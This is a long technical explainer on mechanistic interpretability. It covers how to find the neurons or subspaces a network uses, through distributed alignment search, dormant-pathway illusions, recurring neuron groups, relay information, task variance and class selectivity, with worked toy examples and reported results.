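The researcher first writes down a causal model, a simple program whose variables the network might also compute. For the months task, the variables are the input month, the number of months to add and the output month. The next step is to choose a layer and a position in the text, and to learn a matrix R with k columns, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. These columns span a k-dimensional subspace, meaning a set of k directions and all of their combinations. If h_o is the hidden state on the original input and h_c the one on a second, counterfactual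 input, the patched state is

h = h_o + R(Rᵀh_c − Rᵀh_o)

This replaces the part of the hidden state inside the subspace and leaves the rest unchanged. Training adjusts R but not the network, so that the network's answer after the patch matches the causal model's answer after the same variable is swapped. For example, if the variable is the input month, patching from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should make the network answer "December", which is two months after October. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of new test pairs on which the two answers match.

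In the toy network, the direction (0, 0.71, −0.71, 0), which is the network's own readout scaled to length 1, passes this test on every pair of inputs. Patching along it makes the output match the second input's label whatever the values of n, which is not true of patching any single unit.

MIB, the benchmark whose circuit track compares attribution scores, also has a track for locating causal variables. Mueller and colleagues report that DAS performed best there, while SAE features did no better than the raw coordinates of the hidden state. The track favors DAS, which is trained on the same kind of swap that the track scores, while an SAE is trained without the task. But SAE features should still have beaten the raw coordinates if they were usually closer to the variables the model uses.

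### When a patch works through a dormant pathway

A successful patch doesn't prove that the network stores the variable in the patched subspace. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show why with a network that copies its input x to its output. It has three hidden units:

- a = x, which has no connection to the output
- b = 0, which would affect the output but never varies
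- c = x, which carries the signal

The output is 2b + c, which equals x. We can patch a run with x = −1 by giving it the value that a run with x = +1 has along the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0), which combines a and b. That value differs by 1.41 between the runs, entirely because of a. Adding 1.41 times the direction raises both a and b by 1, so the hidden state changes from (−1, 0, −1) to (0, 1, −1). The output becomes 2 × 1 − 1 = +1, the same as if the patch had replaced c, even though c is still −1.

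Makelov and colleagues call *a* causally disconnected and *b* dormant. Patching *a* alone has no effect because the output doesn't depend on it, and patching *b* alone has no effect because its value is the same in both runs. Patching the combined direction changes the output because the difference in *a* between the runs changes the value of *b*.

In GPT-2 Small, each MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream of only 768 dimensions. Changing the activations along at least 2,304 independent directions, three quarters of the total, therefore can't affect anything later in the network.

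Makelov and colleagues tested GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification, the task with Mary and John. Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on which of the two names came first, and that later heads use this to pick the right one. The MLP in layer 8 seemed to contribute very little. The researchers still used DAS to look for a direction that encodes the order of the names in that MLP's activations, and for another in the residual stream after layer 8. They then patched along each direction between sentences that differed only in the order of the names. A reduction above 100% in the table means that the model came to prefer the wrong name on average.

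| What they patched | Reduction in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| All MLP activations in layer 8 | −8% | 0% |
| The learned direction in those activations | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| The learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

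Patching all of the MLP's activations slightly helped the right answer, but patching a single direction within them removed nearly half of the logit difference. This looks suspicious but isn't conclusive, because patching the direction in the residual stream also had a larger effect than patching the whole stream. Better evidence comes from removing the part of each direction that can't influence later layers. Removing it shouldn't matter, but the MLP direction lost most of its effect, while the residual direction kept nearly all.

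Makelov and colleagues show that patching one direction is roughly equivalent to a simple change to an MLP's weights, of the kind engineers use to edit a single fact. Such an edit can also work by activating a dormant pathway, which may explain why other researchers succeeded in editing facts in layers that didn't seem to store them.

Makelov and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the objection for their own toy network. The activity along (0.71, 0.71, 0) is 0.71x, and the output's weight on that direction is 1.41, so this direction contributes x, the entire output. The contributions from the rest of the hidden state cancel. If we rotate the axes so that one lies along this direction, it looks like the true carrier of the signal, and the other two axes become a disconnected and dormant pair. The original axes seem more natural only because we described the network in terms of a, b and c.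 They reply that in a real transformer, such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components, such as an MLP and the residual stream. They also find it implausible that nearly every MLP between two communicating components contains pathways that cancel perfectly.

Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues argue in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition, and that the cases in GPT-2 are artefacts of how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

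The dispute matters a great deal for ranking neurons but less for changing the model's answer, which the direction does either way. In the four-unit toy network, the direction (0, 0.29, −0.29, 0.91) passes the DAS test perfectly, as does the network's own readout. To switch the label from −1 to +1, patching along either direction raises h2 by 0.5 and lowers h3 by 0.5. Patching along the first also raises h4 by 1.6, which has no effect. But ranking neurons by the size of their weights in that direction would put h4 first, so neurons chosen from a learned subspace need their own ablation test.

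### Did researchers misread the polysemantic neurons?

The case for directions has rested partly on the belief that most neurons are hard to interpret. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire who co-wrote some of the early work, challenged this belief in October 2026. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* describes his new interpretation of the cat-and-car neuron, which is that it responds to the pointed, V-shaped contour shared by cat faces and car fronts. The neuron also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, while rounded shapes push its activation in the opposite direction. Cammarata thinks that neurons often start with one pattern in training and add related ones, like a language neuron that responds to "iy", then to "diy" and then to "do it yourself".

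Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that in 2023, Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. He now estimates that about 70% have one main meaning, based on a random sample of 500. For Qwen3-32B, a newer model, he preliminarily estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so a neuron with one job when positive and an unrelated one when negative would still count as two poles with one job each. Zvi notes in *I Can See Everything* that the jump from 1.7% to 90% isn't a like-for-like comparison. Comparing the two GPT-2 XL figures is fairer because the model is the same, but the tools have changed, and the standard for calling a neuron understood may have too.

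Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind and co-authored the paper on dormant pathways, thinks Cammarata's definition of a neuron with one meaning is too loose. He also worries that a label may describe only part of what a neuron does, since its role can depend on which other neurons fire with it. A label for what activates a neuron also doesn't show whether the output depends on that neuron. *Neurons as an interpretable basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), also from Goodfire, adds some evidence on computation. According to Shilov and colleagues, it reports sparse neuron computation in a larger Qwen model, along with short descriptions that predict when neurons activate strongly.

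### Small circuits for subject-verb agreement

Arora and colleagues tested whether a small set of neurons can control a behaviour as well as a small set of SAE features. Their benchmark has four kinds of sentence, from "The parents" (followed by "are") to "The athlete that the managers like" (followed by "does"), which puts another noun and verb between the subject and its verb. For each kind, they used 300 pairs of sentences to choose the units and 40 other pairs to test them. They counted the same neuron at two positions in the text as two units.

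They calculated faithfulness with MIB's formula, but gave the units outside the circuit their mean activations instead of counterfactual ones. They also measured completeness, which shows how much of the behaviour the rest of the model can still produce. Let m(C) be the average logit difference when the model keeps only the circuit C. Let C̄ be all the units outside the circuit, M the whole model and ∅ the empty circuit. Then

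completeness = (m(C̄) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1, because it preserves the behaviour by itself, and a completeness of 0, because nothing outside it can produce the behaviour. (The name is confusing, because a lower completeness score is better.)

Both scores are averages, so they can miss a neuron that cancels a distractor, as the average margin did in the toy network. There, h2 alone would get a perfect score on both, although without h3 the network does no better than guessing.

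Earlier comparisons between neurons and SAE features used MLP outputs as the neurons. This put neurons at a disadvantage, because circuits of MLP activations are about a hundred times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs. SAE features still needed slightly fewer units than MLP activations when units were scored with integrated gradients, but the difference disappeared when they were scored with RelP. The RelP circuit of about 200 activations scored nearly perfectly on both measures.

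The evaluation favoured SAEs by letting an SAE circuit include the error term, which contains everything the SAE failed to reconstruct, as a single unit. The result also held when the researchers chose neurons without using paired sentences, so it doesn't depend on perfectly matched counterfactuals. However, the sentences were short and built from templates, and agreement may be unusually easy to trace to a few neurons.

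A second experiment used 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For the Dallas question, attribution selected 257 neurons in the chat version of the model. The researchers picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them by hand into six groups, including one for Texas and one for producing a capital. Rescaling a group's activations changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. Suppressing the Texas group, for example, made the model name the capital of another state. Changing a single neuron from the capital group switched the answer from the capital to the state on most of the 50 questions. This is strong evidence that some neurons have a specific effect, but choosing only 23 of the 257 neurons leaves most of the circuit unexplained.

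### Groups of neurons that recur across prompts

Both experiments began with a task the researchers had chosen. Shilov and colleagues instead looked for groups of neurons, then worked out what they do. They ran Llama 3.1 8B on ten million passages of web text, Wikipedia and mathematics, and selected the top five neurons in each layer by activation × gradient, the best of the eight scores they compared. They then drew a graph linking pairs of neurons that were selected together unusually often.

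Two neurons that are each selected often will sometimes be selected together by chance. If two independent neurons were each selected on 1% of ten million prompts, both would be selected on about 1,000. Shilov and colleagues therefore kept a link only if the number of joint selections was at least eight standard deviations above the expected number, which in this example means about 250 extra prompts. They then used an algorithm to divide the graph into densely linked groups at six levels of detail. They set aside 17 "always-on" neurons, which the score had selected on more than 20% of prompts.

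To test a group, they measured how far an ablation moves the model's predictions for the next word. If p is the original probability of each word and q its probability after the ablation, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is

D(p‖q) = Σ p · log(p/q)

A group of neurons explains a set of layers on a prompt if the divergence is at least 0.7 in the removal test and at most 0.2 in the retention test, which also keeps the always-on neurons. If the model was certain of a word, a divergence of 0.7 means that the word's probability has fallen to about 50%, and 0.2 means about 82%.

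A third test sets all MLP neurons in those layers to zero, except the always-on ones, and requires a divergence of at least 0.7. This matters because keeping a group would prove little if the prediction barely depended on those layers.

One group has six neurons in six layers between 2 and 14, and it makes the model continue with a word that starts with a vowel after "an". After "Diagnostic services play an", the model's top word is "essential", but without the group it is "crucial". To check that the group isn't limited to prompts on which it passed the tests, the researchers tried it on 8,000 random prompts ending in "an":

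| What stays active in the six layers | Median divergence | Mean change in the top word's probability |
|---|---|---|
| All MLP neurons except the six | 4.99 | 0.42 |
| Only the four always-on neurons | 3.15 | 0.38 |
| The six and the four always-on neurons | 0.053 | 0.08 |

Keeping just ten of the 86,016 MLP neurons in the six layers preserves most predictions. Removing only the six neurons does more damage than removing them along with nearly all the others. A plausible reason is that the other neurons keep promoting words that fit the topic but don't start with a vowel, and the six neurons normally override this effect.

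No member of the group is essential. On 100 prompts, the researchers kept only the group and the always-on neurons, and then removed every possible combination of members:

| Members removed | Mean divergence |
|---|---|
| None | 0.06 |
| Any one | 0.06–0.07 |
| Those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| Those in layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| All except the one in layer 14 | 0.68 |
| All six | 4.56 |

Shilov and colleagues describe this as redundant voting, because the neurons push towards a similar result and can make up for a missing one. Ablating neurons one at a time would probably have given all six a score near zero, even though the group is necessary. The neuron in layer 14 is the strongest alone, but the model does almost as well without it. Redundancy varies between groups, however. In a group that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from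 0.05 to 7.37.

### What the unexplained prompts show

Groups of at most 128 neurons explained at least one layer's contribution on 10.3% of about ten million new prompts, compared with about 3% for shuffled groups. The share fell to 8.7% when a single group had to explain at least four layers together, and to 3.3% for at least twelve. Groups limited to 16 neurons still covered 6.7% of prompts.

Much of this coverage comes from simple behaviours. A language model sorted the groups by function. It labelled 42.3% of them as completing common phrases such as "each other" and 19.5% as mainly lowering the probability of a particular word. Groups for grammar were 2.9% of the total but covered 15.3% of the explained prompts. Groups for retrieval and computation covered 2.9% of those prompts. The labels may be inaccurate, but they suggest the method has mostly found sparse mechanisms for choosing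 words rather than for reasoning.

The other 90% of prompts aren't evidence that the model uses directions spread over many neurons. A prompt counts as unexplained if the right group is missing from the collection. The gradient score may miss some neurons, and the grouping algorithm puts each neuron in only one group at each level of detail, even if the neuron works with several groups. The search also covers only the last position in the text, so it can't find a mechanism that starts at an earlier word. And if removing the MLP neurons in the tested layers hardly changes the prediction, no group can pass, however few neurons the model uses.

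More data alone would probably not close the gap. In the earlier comparison, groups from about one million prompts scored 9.94% on the same measure, so ten times as much text raised the score only slightly, to 10.3%, although the two experiments weren't identical. The remaining 90% doesn't show that there are more sparse groups to find. The 10.3% also doesn't mean that anyone has explained one prediction in ten from start to finish, because a prompt counts even if a group accounts for only one of the model's 32 layers.

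### Twenty-eight neurons for addition

Feucht and colleagues combined the two approaches by using a learned subspace to find individual neurons. They applied DAS to four tasks in Llama 3.1 8B: adding months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. At the last position in the text, they could swap the input month with nearly 100% accuracy just before the MLP in layer 18. Just after the MLP, accuracy for the input month fell by about 80 percentage points, and they could swap the output month instead. This suggests that the MLP combines the two inputs.

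They then patched the output subspace from "six months after August" into a prompt for plain addition, and the model answered 14. August is the eighth month, so the model apparently computes 6 + 8 = 14 first and converts 14 to February later. When the model gave the wrong month for questions such as "twenty months after October", the patch still recovered the correct sum in 63% of cases.

The intermediate sum isn't the structure that an observer would notice first. At the position of the input month, the hidden states of the twelve months form a circle, which is visible within the first five principal components. A natural guess is that the model adds months by moving around this circle. But at the last position, where the addition happens, the researchers couldn't reliably find a circle for the output until layers 22 to 25. In layer 18, they found circles with periods such as 2, 5, 10 and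 20, which suit ordinary decimal numbers. For a sum s and a period T, the coordinates on the circle are

(cos(2πs/T), sin(2πs/T))

The circle with period 10 encodes the last digit, so 14 and 24 fall at the same point on it. They fall at different points on the circle with period 20, and the circle with period 2 separates even sums from odd ones.

To find the neurons that produce the sum, Feucht and colleagues used the vector dᵢ that neuron i writes to the residual stream. They measured how much of it lies in the output subspace:

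ωᵢ = ‖Rᵀdᵢ‖ / ‖dᵢ‖

The subspace for addition had 16 dimensions, so a random vector would score about √(16/4,096), or 0.06. Only 28 of the layer's 14,336 neurons scored above 0.4. On the other tasks, every neuron that scored above 0.4 was among these 28, except for one on the hours task.

Setting the 28 neurons to zero reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. Keeping them and setting all other MLP neurons in layer 18 to zero left it at 86%. A dormant pathway can't explain these results, because the ablations don't depend on patching the subspace. The sum therefore sits in directions of the residual stream, but a few neurons write most of it there. Ranking MLP activations can find those neurons, but ranking the stream's individual coordinates is the wrong way to look for the sum, because its directions span many coordinates.

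The 28 neurons fall into clusters, each of which writes to the circle for one period. For 18 + 4, the neurons with period 5 together push towards the position for 22 on their circle, and the other clusters do the same on theirs. When the researchers set only the two neurons with period 2 to zero, the model gave more probability to neighbouring answers with the wrong parity.

The list is probably incomplete. Most of the drop from 95% to 86% came from sums of two large numbers, which suggests that the threshold excluded some neurons with long periods. The selection also depends on the subspace that DAS found. As a partial check, Shilov and colleagues ranked the neurons in layer 18 by activation × gradient, which doesn't use that subspace. Their top 40 included 17 of the 28 neurons for addition and 14 of the 15 that Feucht and colleagues had found for weekdays.

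## How are the relevant units found in a recurrent network?

A recurrent network reuses the same units at every time step, so a unit can hold the task variable at one step and something else at the next. For example, two units, A and B, might swap activations at each step. If the label enters A at step 1, it is in B at step 2, in A at step 3 and in B at step 4, when the network reads its answer from B. Scoring the units at step 4 identifies only B. Setting A to zero at step 1 or 3 destroys the answer, but setting it to zero at step 2 doesn't affect it. Scores and ablations are therefore specific to a time step. Ablating a unit at one step also disturbs every later step, because the network computes each hidden state from the previous one.

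A recurrent unit can also hold the variable long before the output depends on it. Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, trained a network of 256 units to remember the direction of a stimulus and report it after a delay. While the stimulus was on, the hidden states for different directions differed only in ways that the output weights didn't pass to the output. At the signal to respond, the ring of states that stored the direction rotated until the output weights passed it to the output. A gradient of the current output during the delay would miss this memory, so the score has to use the output at the time of the response. The same applies to oblique networks, where strong activity that doesn't affect the current output may shape a later one.

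### Relay information

Hintze and Adami (2023), in *Detecting Information Relays in Deep Neural Networks*, measure how much of the link between a network's input and its answer runs through a given set of units. They developed the measure for feed-forward networks. Let X_in be the correct label of an input and X_out the network's answer. Split the hidden units into a candidate set Y_R and the remaining units Y₀. The relay information of the candidate set is

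I_R = I(X_in; X_out; Y_R | Y₀) = I(X_in; X_out | Y₀) − I(X_in; X_out | Y_R, Y₀)

The first term on the right is the information the label and the answer share when we know the state of the remaining units. The second is the information they share when we also know the state of the candidate set. The difference is the shared information that the candidate set accounts for. Hintze and Adami round each unit's activation to one of two levels so that they can estimate these quantities from a limited number of inputs.

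With N units there are 2^N possible sets, so they use a greedy algorithm:

1. Put all units in Y_R.
2. Try moving each unit to Y₀, and compute how much information the rest of Y_R still relays.
3. Permanently move the unit whose removal leaves the most.
4. Repeat until one unit is left.

The order of removal ranks the units from least to most important. A unit's score is the total information lost up to and including its own removal, because the loss from that removal alone would be misleading. For example, if the label is the product of two units that are each +1 or −1, both units are essential, but removing either one loses all the information about the label, so removing the other afterwards loses none.

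The algorithm can fail when units are redundant. If two units are copies of each other, removing one costs nothing, so the algorithm may pick either, and the unit that it removes first looks unimportant. (The formula, taken literally, gives a different result. Once one copy is in Y₀, the other adds nothing to it, so the relay information drops to zero. The published algorithm avoids this at the first step by conditioning on Y₀ as it was before the move.)

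In the toy network, rounding erases the signal from the only unit that passes it on. The four values of h2 are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. The best split into two levels is at zero, but the level then depends on n instead of y. The algorithm discards h1, h2 and h3 without loss and ends with h4, which gets the full bit of relay information despite having no connection to the output. Finer rounding would give h2 some relay information but wouldn't rule out h4. When a network is always right, X_out equals X_in, so including the network's answer adds no information beyond the label. Relay information then measures encoded information, and only an intervention can show whether the network uses it.

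### The test on handwritten digits

Hintze and Adami tested the method on MNIST digits with two networks of 20 hidden units. They trained one network on all ten digits. The other was a control with a known answer, assembled from ten small networks that each had two hidden units and were trained to recognise one digit. In the control, the algorithm correctly gave high scores to each digit's own pair of units. In the network trained on all ten digits, information about each digit was spread over many units with no clear structure. Some high-scoring units were also dispensable when removed individually, which suggests redundancy.

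Checking all of the roughly one million sets took about 24 hours on a desktop computer. The greedy algorithm needs only 210 evaluations and took about 30 seconds. Fewer than 0.9% of the sets held more information than the one it chose. Hintze and Adami conclude that the algorithm finds the right set in almost all cases. The result shows that the chosen set was good, but it doesn't show that it was the best, because 0.9% of a million sets allows for up to about 9,000 better ones.

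They then set groups of units to zero and measured the damage. In a regression that also included group size, relay information explained at least 75% of the variation in damage in the control network and at least 45% in the ordinary one. The result for the ordinary network is more relevant because real networks, unlike the control, are not assembled from separate parts.

### Information that moves between units

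*Identifying Information-Transfer Nodes in a Recurrent Neural Network Reveals Dynamic Representations* (Hintze, Najam and Schossau, 2025) extends the method to recurrent networks by computing relay information separately at each time step. Most of the analysis starts only after all the relevant inputs have arrived, so that the network is storing information rather than still computing it. The task has to end in a classification. The method wouldn't suit a network that outputs a running total, for example, because the network's hidden state reflects the whole history of inputs.

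The paper compared three architectures with 12 recurrent units each: the simple recurrent network from the first section, the gated recurrent unit (GRU) and long short-term memory (LSTM). The GRU and LSTM have learned gates that control how much of the old state to keep. In the memory task, the network had to remember whether each of three sensors had deviated upwards or downwards. In the block task, it watched a moving block and later reported its size, direction and brightness. Each task therefore had three binary variables, which the paper calls concepts.

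One to five blank steps separated the last informative input from the answer. Some networks always had the same delay, while others had a random delay for each sequence. Hintze and colleagues trained 20 networks for every combination of task, delay and architecture, 720 in all, and kept only those that reached 98% accuracy.

The researchers tested the rankings by setting units to zero just after all the information had arrived. They started by zeroing all 12 units, then zeroed progressively fewer until only the unit ranked highest for a particular concept was set to zero. In both tasks and all three architectures, accuracy fell more for that concept than for the other two. The separation between concepts was incomplete because many units relayed more than one.

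The three items of the memory task appeared at steps 4, 7 and 10. In GRUs and LSTMs, each item settled in a stable set of units after about three steps. In simple recurrent networks, it kept moving from unit to unit. In these networks, a ranking of units made at one step would therefore be unreliable for finding the units that carry the item at the next, even though the network retained the item correctly throughout.

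Hintze and colleagues suggest that this movement of information may help explain why simple recurrent networks struggle with long delays. But it depended heavily on training: it was pronounced in simple networks trained with one fixed delay, while those trained with random delays kept information in place much as GRUs and LSTMs did. This is probably because, with a fixed delay, the information has to be in the right units only when the network answers. With a random delay, the same output weights have to work at any of five steps, which favours a stable code. The movement is therefore not simply a defect of the architecture, and it did no harm at the delay used in training.

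As a further check, they removed units from one network's hidden states and used PCA to plot what remained. They report that removing the units with the least relay information separated the remembered items more clearly than removing random units. This evidence is weak because it comes from a single network and because they reverse the usual meaning of two of the three clustering scores when describing the results.

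### Why the method suits small networks

The greedy algorithm's running time grows at least as fast as the square of the number of units. Hintze and Adami estimate that it would take about 24 hours on a network of 1,000 units, but this assumes that each evaluation takes no longer than it does with 20 units.

The amount of data is a more basic problem. Even with each unit's value rounded to one of two levels, 20 units have about a million possible joint states, but MNIST has only 60,000 training images. The estimates worked because training had concentrated the hidden states into roughly ten common patterns, about one per digit. A language model's hidden states vary in far more ways, so most joint states in a sample would occur only once, and the estimated information would be meaningless.

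Rounding can also hide information in networks of any size. Hintze and colleagues give the example of a unit with four values, −1, −0.2, 0.2 and 1, where the sign encodes a block's brightness and the magnitude encodes its size. Rounding these values to two levels keeps the brightness but loses the size.

### Task variance

For recurrent networks with hundreds of units that perform several tasks, researchers often use task variance, which is much easier to compute. For unit i and task A, it is

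TV_i(A) = average over time steps t of Var_c[h_i(c, t)]

where c runs over the conditions of the task, such as the different stimuli. A comparison between two tasks uses the fractional task variance:

FTV_i(A, B) = (TV_i(A) − TV_i(B)) / (TV_i(A) + TV_i(B))

It is +1 if the unit varies only in task A, −1 if it varies only in task B, and 0 if it varies equally in both.

Measuring a unit's variance across conditions and comparing it between tasks fixes two problems with plain activation variance. A unit that rises the same way in every trial has high variance over time but zero task variance, because its activation at each step is the same in all conditions. Comparing between tasks also removes the effect of a unit's arbitrary scale, because rescaling its activations multiplies its variance by the same factor in every task.

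The result still depends on what varies within each task. Suppose we treat the toy network as having two tasks, one in which only y varies and another in which only n varies:

| Unit | Task variance when only y varies | Task variance when only n varies | Fractional task variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 = 5n | 0 | 25 | −1 |
| h2 = 0.5y + n | 0.25 | 1 | −0.6 |
| h3 = n | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| h4 = 0.8y | 0.64 | 0 | +1 |

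Unit h1 no longer looks relevant to y, but h4 still ranks first and h3 appears to have nothing to do with y. If n also varied within the first task, that task's variances would equal the plain variances, and h1 would rank first again. Conditioning on the task removes variation from other tasks, but it doesn't remove irrelevant variation within the task or show what the output depends on.

After measuring task variance, researchers usually ablate units to check whether the network uses them. Sikarwar and Zhang (2023), in *Decoding the Enigma*, trained recurrent networks and transformers on ten tests of working memory. They grouped the units of a 256-unit LSTM by their task variances and found eight clusters, including one selective for recalling highlighted squares on a grid and another for remembering the order of patterns. Removing a cluster lowered accuracy on the matching tasks, so task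 variance had identified units that the network used. Such clusters appeared mostly in smaller networks. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* used the same approach on networks that perform five tasks and consistently found one cluster active in all five tasks and others specialised for one or two.

Averaging over a whole trial can still mix different computations, because a network may use different units to process a stimulus, store it and respond. Driscoll and colleagues therefore calculated the variance separately for each period of each of 15 tasks. They found clusters of units that perform a particular computation, such as holding a direction in memory, in several tasks. Removing a cluster impaired specific abilities.

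Driscoll and colleagues found that the shared computations corresponded to clusters of units when activations could only be positive. A network can also implement the same computations along directions that mix many units. Every unit then varies in every task, so task variance cannot be used to identify specialised units. Clusters can also form when activations can be negative, as in Sikarwar and Zhang's LSTM.

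### Can noise label the relevant neurons?

So far, a good score has been one that ignores noise. *Flexible information routing in neural populations through stochastic comodulation* (Haimerl, Savin and Simoncelli, 2019) proposes that noise could help one brain area identify the relevant neurons in another. In V4, part of the monkey visual cortex, neurons share random fluctuations in activity, and these fluctuations are stronger in neurons that carry information about the current task. A decoder that knows the shared fluctuation could therefore use it as a label and read from the neurons that follow it, even though shared noise seems harmful because averaging over neurons can't remove it.

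They tested this in a simulated population, not a trained recurrent network. If neuron n would normally fire at rate λ_n(s) for stimulus s, its average spike count at time t is

λ_n(s) · exp(w_n m_t − σ² w_n²/2)

Here m_t is the shared fluctuation, with mean 0 and variance σ², and w_n is how strongly it affects the neuron. The last term keeps the fluctuation from raising the neuron's average rate. The decoder sets the size of each neuron's weight to the average product of the fluctuation and the spike count k_nt:

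|a_n| = (1/T) Σ_t m_t k_nt

Neuron n's expected weight is λ̄_n σ² w_n, where λ̄_n is its mean rate over the stimuli. A neuron with a mean rate of 10 that the fluctuation doesn't affect (w_n = 0) has an expected weight of 0. A neuron with a mean rate of 5, w_n = 1 and σ² = 0.1 has an expected weight of 0.5. Ranking by mean activity would put the first neuron ahead of the second.

The decoder still has to learn from feedback whether each neuron counts for or against a stimulus, but a few tens of trials are enough to get about 90% of these signs right when the fluctuations are weak to moderate. Learning all the weights from feedback would take many more trials.

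In the main simulation, only 50 of 5,000 neurons were active, and only 12 of those distinguished the two stimuli. A decoder that learned the signs but gave every neuron equal weight was close to chance, and weighting neurons by their mean activity did only slightly better. The decoder guided by the fluctuation performed nearly as well as an ideal decoder given every neuron's properties. It did best at an intermediate noise level, because weak fluctuations don't label the neurons clearly and strong ones corrupt the signal. Its advantage was largest when few of the active neurons were informative. When more than half were informative, weighting by mean activity also worked reasonably well.

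Haimerl and colleagues don't explain how the fluctuation reaches the right neurons or how the decoder gets access to it. In an artificial network, an engineer would have to add noise to each unit in proportion to its relevance, which requires knowing the relevance already. The method could pass that knowledge to another part of the network, but it can't replace the scores that produce it.

### Noise that makes networks drop irrelevant information

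Noise during training can also change what a network represents. In *Effects of noise and metabolic cost on cortical task representations*, Stroud, Wojcik and colleagues (2024) trained recurrent networks of 50 units on a task with two kinds of irrelevant information. The network first receives a colour, then a shape that is either thick or thin, while the colour stays on. The combination of colour and shape determines whether a reward follows. Width is always irrelevant, and colour is irrelevant until the shape appears.

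They added independent random noise to each unit and penalised high activity, as a stand-in for the energy that neurons use:

loss = prediction error + (λ/2) Σ_t ‖r(t)‖²

where r(t) is the hidden state at time t and λ sets the strength of the penalty. They trained ten networks at each of 25 combinations of noise and penalty, then used linear probes to test what the hidden states contained.

| Noise | Activity penalty | Colour before it matters | Width |
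|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Easy to read | Easy to read |
| High | Low | Easy to read | Hard to read |
| Low | High | Easy to read | Hard to read |
| Medium | Medium | Hard to read | Hard to read |

All of these networks were highly accurate, and only a combination of strong noise and a strong penalty reduced performance. So accuracy alone doesn't show how much irrelevant information a network holds, and how reliable variance is as a score depends partly on how the network was trained. For example, training the toy network further with an activity penalty would shrink the irrelevant h1 and make variance a better guide.

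A mathematical analysis of a simpler linear model helps explain the result. The relevant stimulus is easy to read despite noise when the network responds strongly to it and weakly to the irrelevant one, and when the two responses point in different directions. An activity penalty favours weak responses to both stimuli, but only a strong response to the relevant one improves accuracy enough to outweigh the penalty.

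Colour is harder to suppress than width because the network needs it later. Each unit has an internal value x and an activation r = max(x, 0). Stroud and colleagues found that networks with medium noise and a medium penalty tended to give colour a negative input. For example, suppose two colours set x to −1 and −2. The activation is 0 for both, so the unit adds nothing to the penalty. If the shape then adds 3, the activations become 2 and 1, and the colour affects the output. Probing or ablating r during the first period would therefore suggest that the unit is irrelevant to colour, but a probe on x would distinguish the two colours.

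The networks were compared with recordings of 376 neurons in the prefrontal cortex of two monkeys, starting from the monkeys' first session with the task. As the monkeys learned, width became harder to decode, and so did colour in the period before it mattered. The combination of colour and shape became easier to decode. Firing rates also fell, especially before the shape appeared. Networks with medium noise and a medium penalty changed most like the recorded neurons.

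The match supports the idea that the cortex learns to suppress irrelevant information. The evidence that the brain and the networks use the same mechanism is weaker, and eLife, which published the work, called it incomplete in its editorial assessment. The strength of the input weights before training also affects what a network suppresses, as noise does. When Stroud and colleagues used larger starting weights, the effect was much the same as reducing noise, and all the stimuli stayed easy to read.

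## Do claims about special-purpose neurons survive causal tests?

Many researchers rank neurons and then name the top ones after a job, calling them knowledge neurons, hallucination neurons, safety neurons or neurons for a particular language. Such a name implies that the model needs these neurons for that job, that it needs them less for other jobs, and that a different sample of data would identify the same ones. Neurons can predict a behaviour very well without meeting any of these conditions.

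### The checks that such a claim needs

- Test the neurons on data that played no part in choosing them. Gemma 3 4B, a small language model, has 348,160 MLP neurons. If every one of them guessed a yes-or-no label at random, the best would still match (or mismatch) about 73 of 100 labels.
- Compare them with random neurons from the same layers that are about equally active. Setting neurons to zero disturbs a model more if they are very active or sit in a sensitive layer, so a random set of the same size isn't enough.
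- Measure the effect on unrelated tasks, because neurons that the model needs for everything will also look important for the task under study.
- Repeat the selection on other samples of the data and count how many neurons recur.
- Ablate the whole set as well as its members one by one. Members that can replace each other look unimportant individually, and a single member may be responsible for the effect of the whole set.

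*Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026), a search for neurons behind invented references, shows that random controls matter because suppressing random neurons can also damage a model's output. The output was still valid JSON, a standard data format, in all cases when the chosen neurons were suppressed, but in only 97.0% of cases when the same number of random neurons were suppressed.

### Class-selective neurons

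In image classifiers, some units respond much more to one class, such as dogs, than to the others. A common measure of this is the class selectivity index:

SI = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's mean activation for its favourite class and μ_rest is its mean for all the other classes. The index assumes that activations can't be negative. It is 0 for a unit that responds equally to every class and 1 for one that responds to only one class. If we replace negative activations in the toy network with zero, the index is 0 for h1, 0.5 for h2, 0 for h3 and 1 for h4. It therefore ranks the disconnected h4 first, as other scores based on labels do.

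In 2018, Ari Morcos and colleagues reported that networks with more selective units generalised no better to new images, and sometimes worse. Later results conflicted. One team confirmed the finding when it removed single units, but when it removed many units together, it found signs that selectivity helps. Another team found that removing a selective unit lowered accuracy on some classes, not always the one the unit responded to most, and raised it on others, so the damage didn't show in overall accuracy.

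Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, argue that ablation can't settle the question. It removes a unit from a network that learned to rely on it, and doesn't test whether the network had to learn selective units in the first place. They therefore changed selectivity during training, by minimising

loss = classification error − α · (mean selectivity index)

A negative α penalises selective units and a positive α rewards them. They trained 20 networks for each setting.

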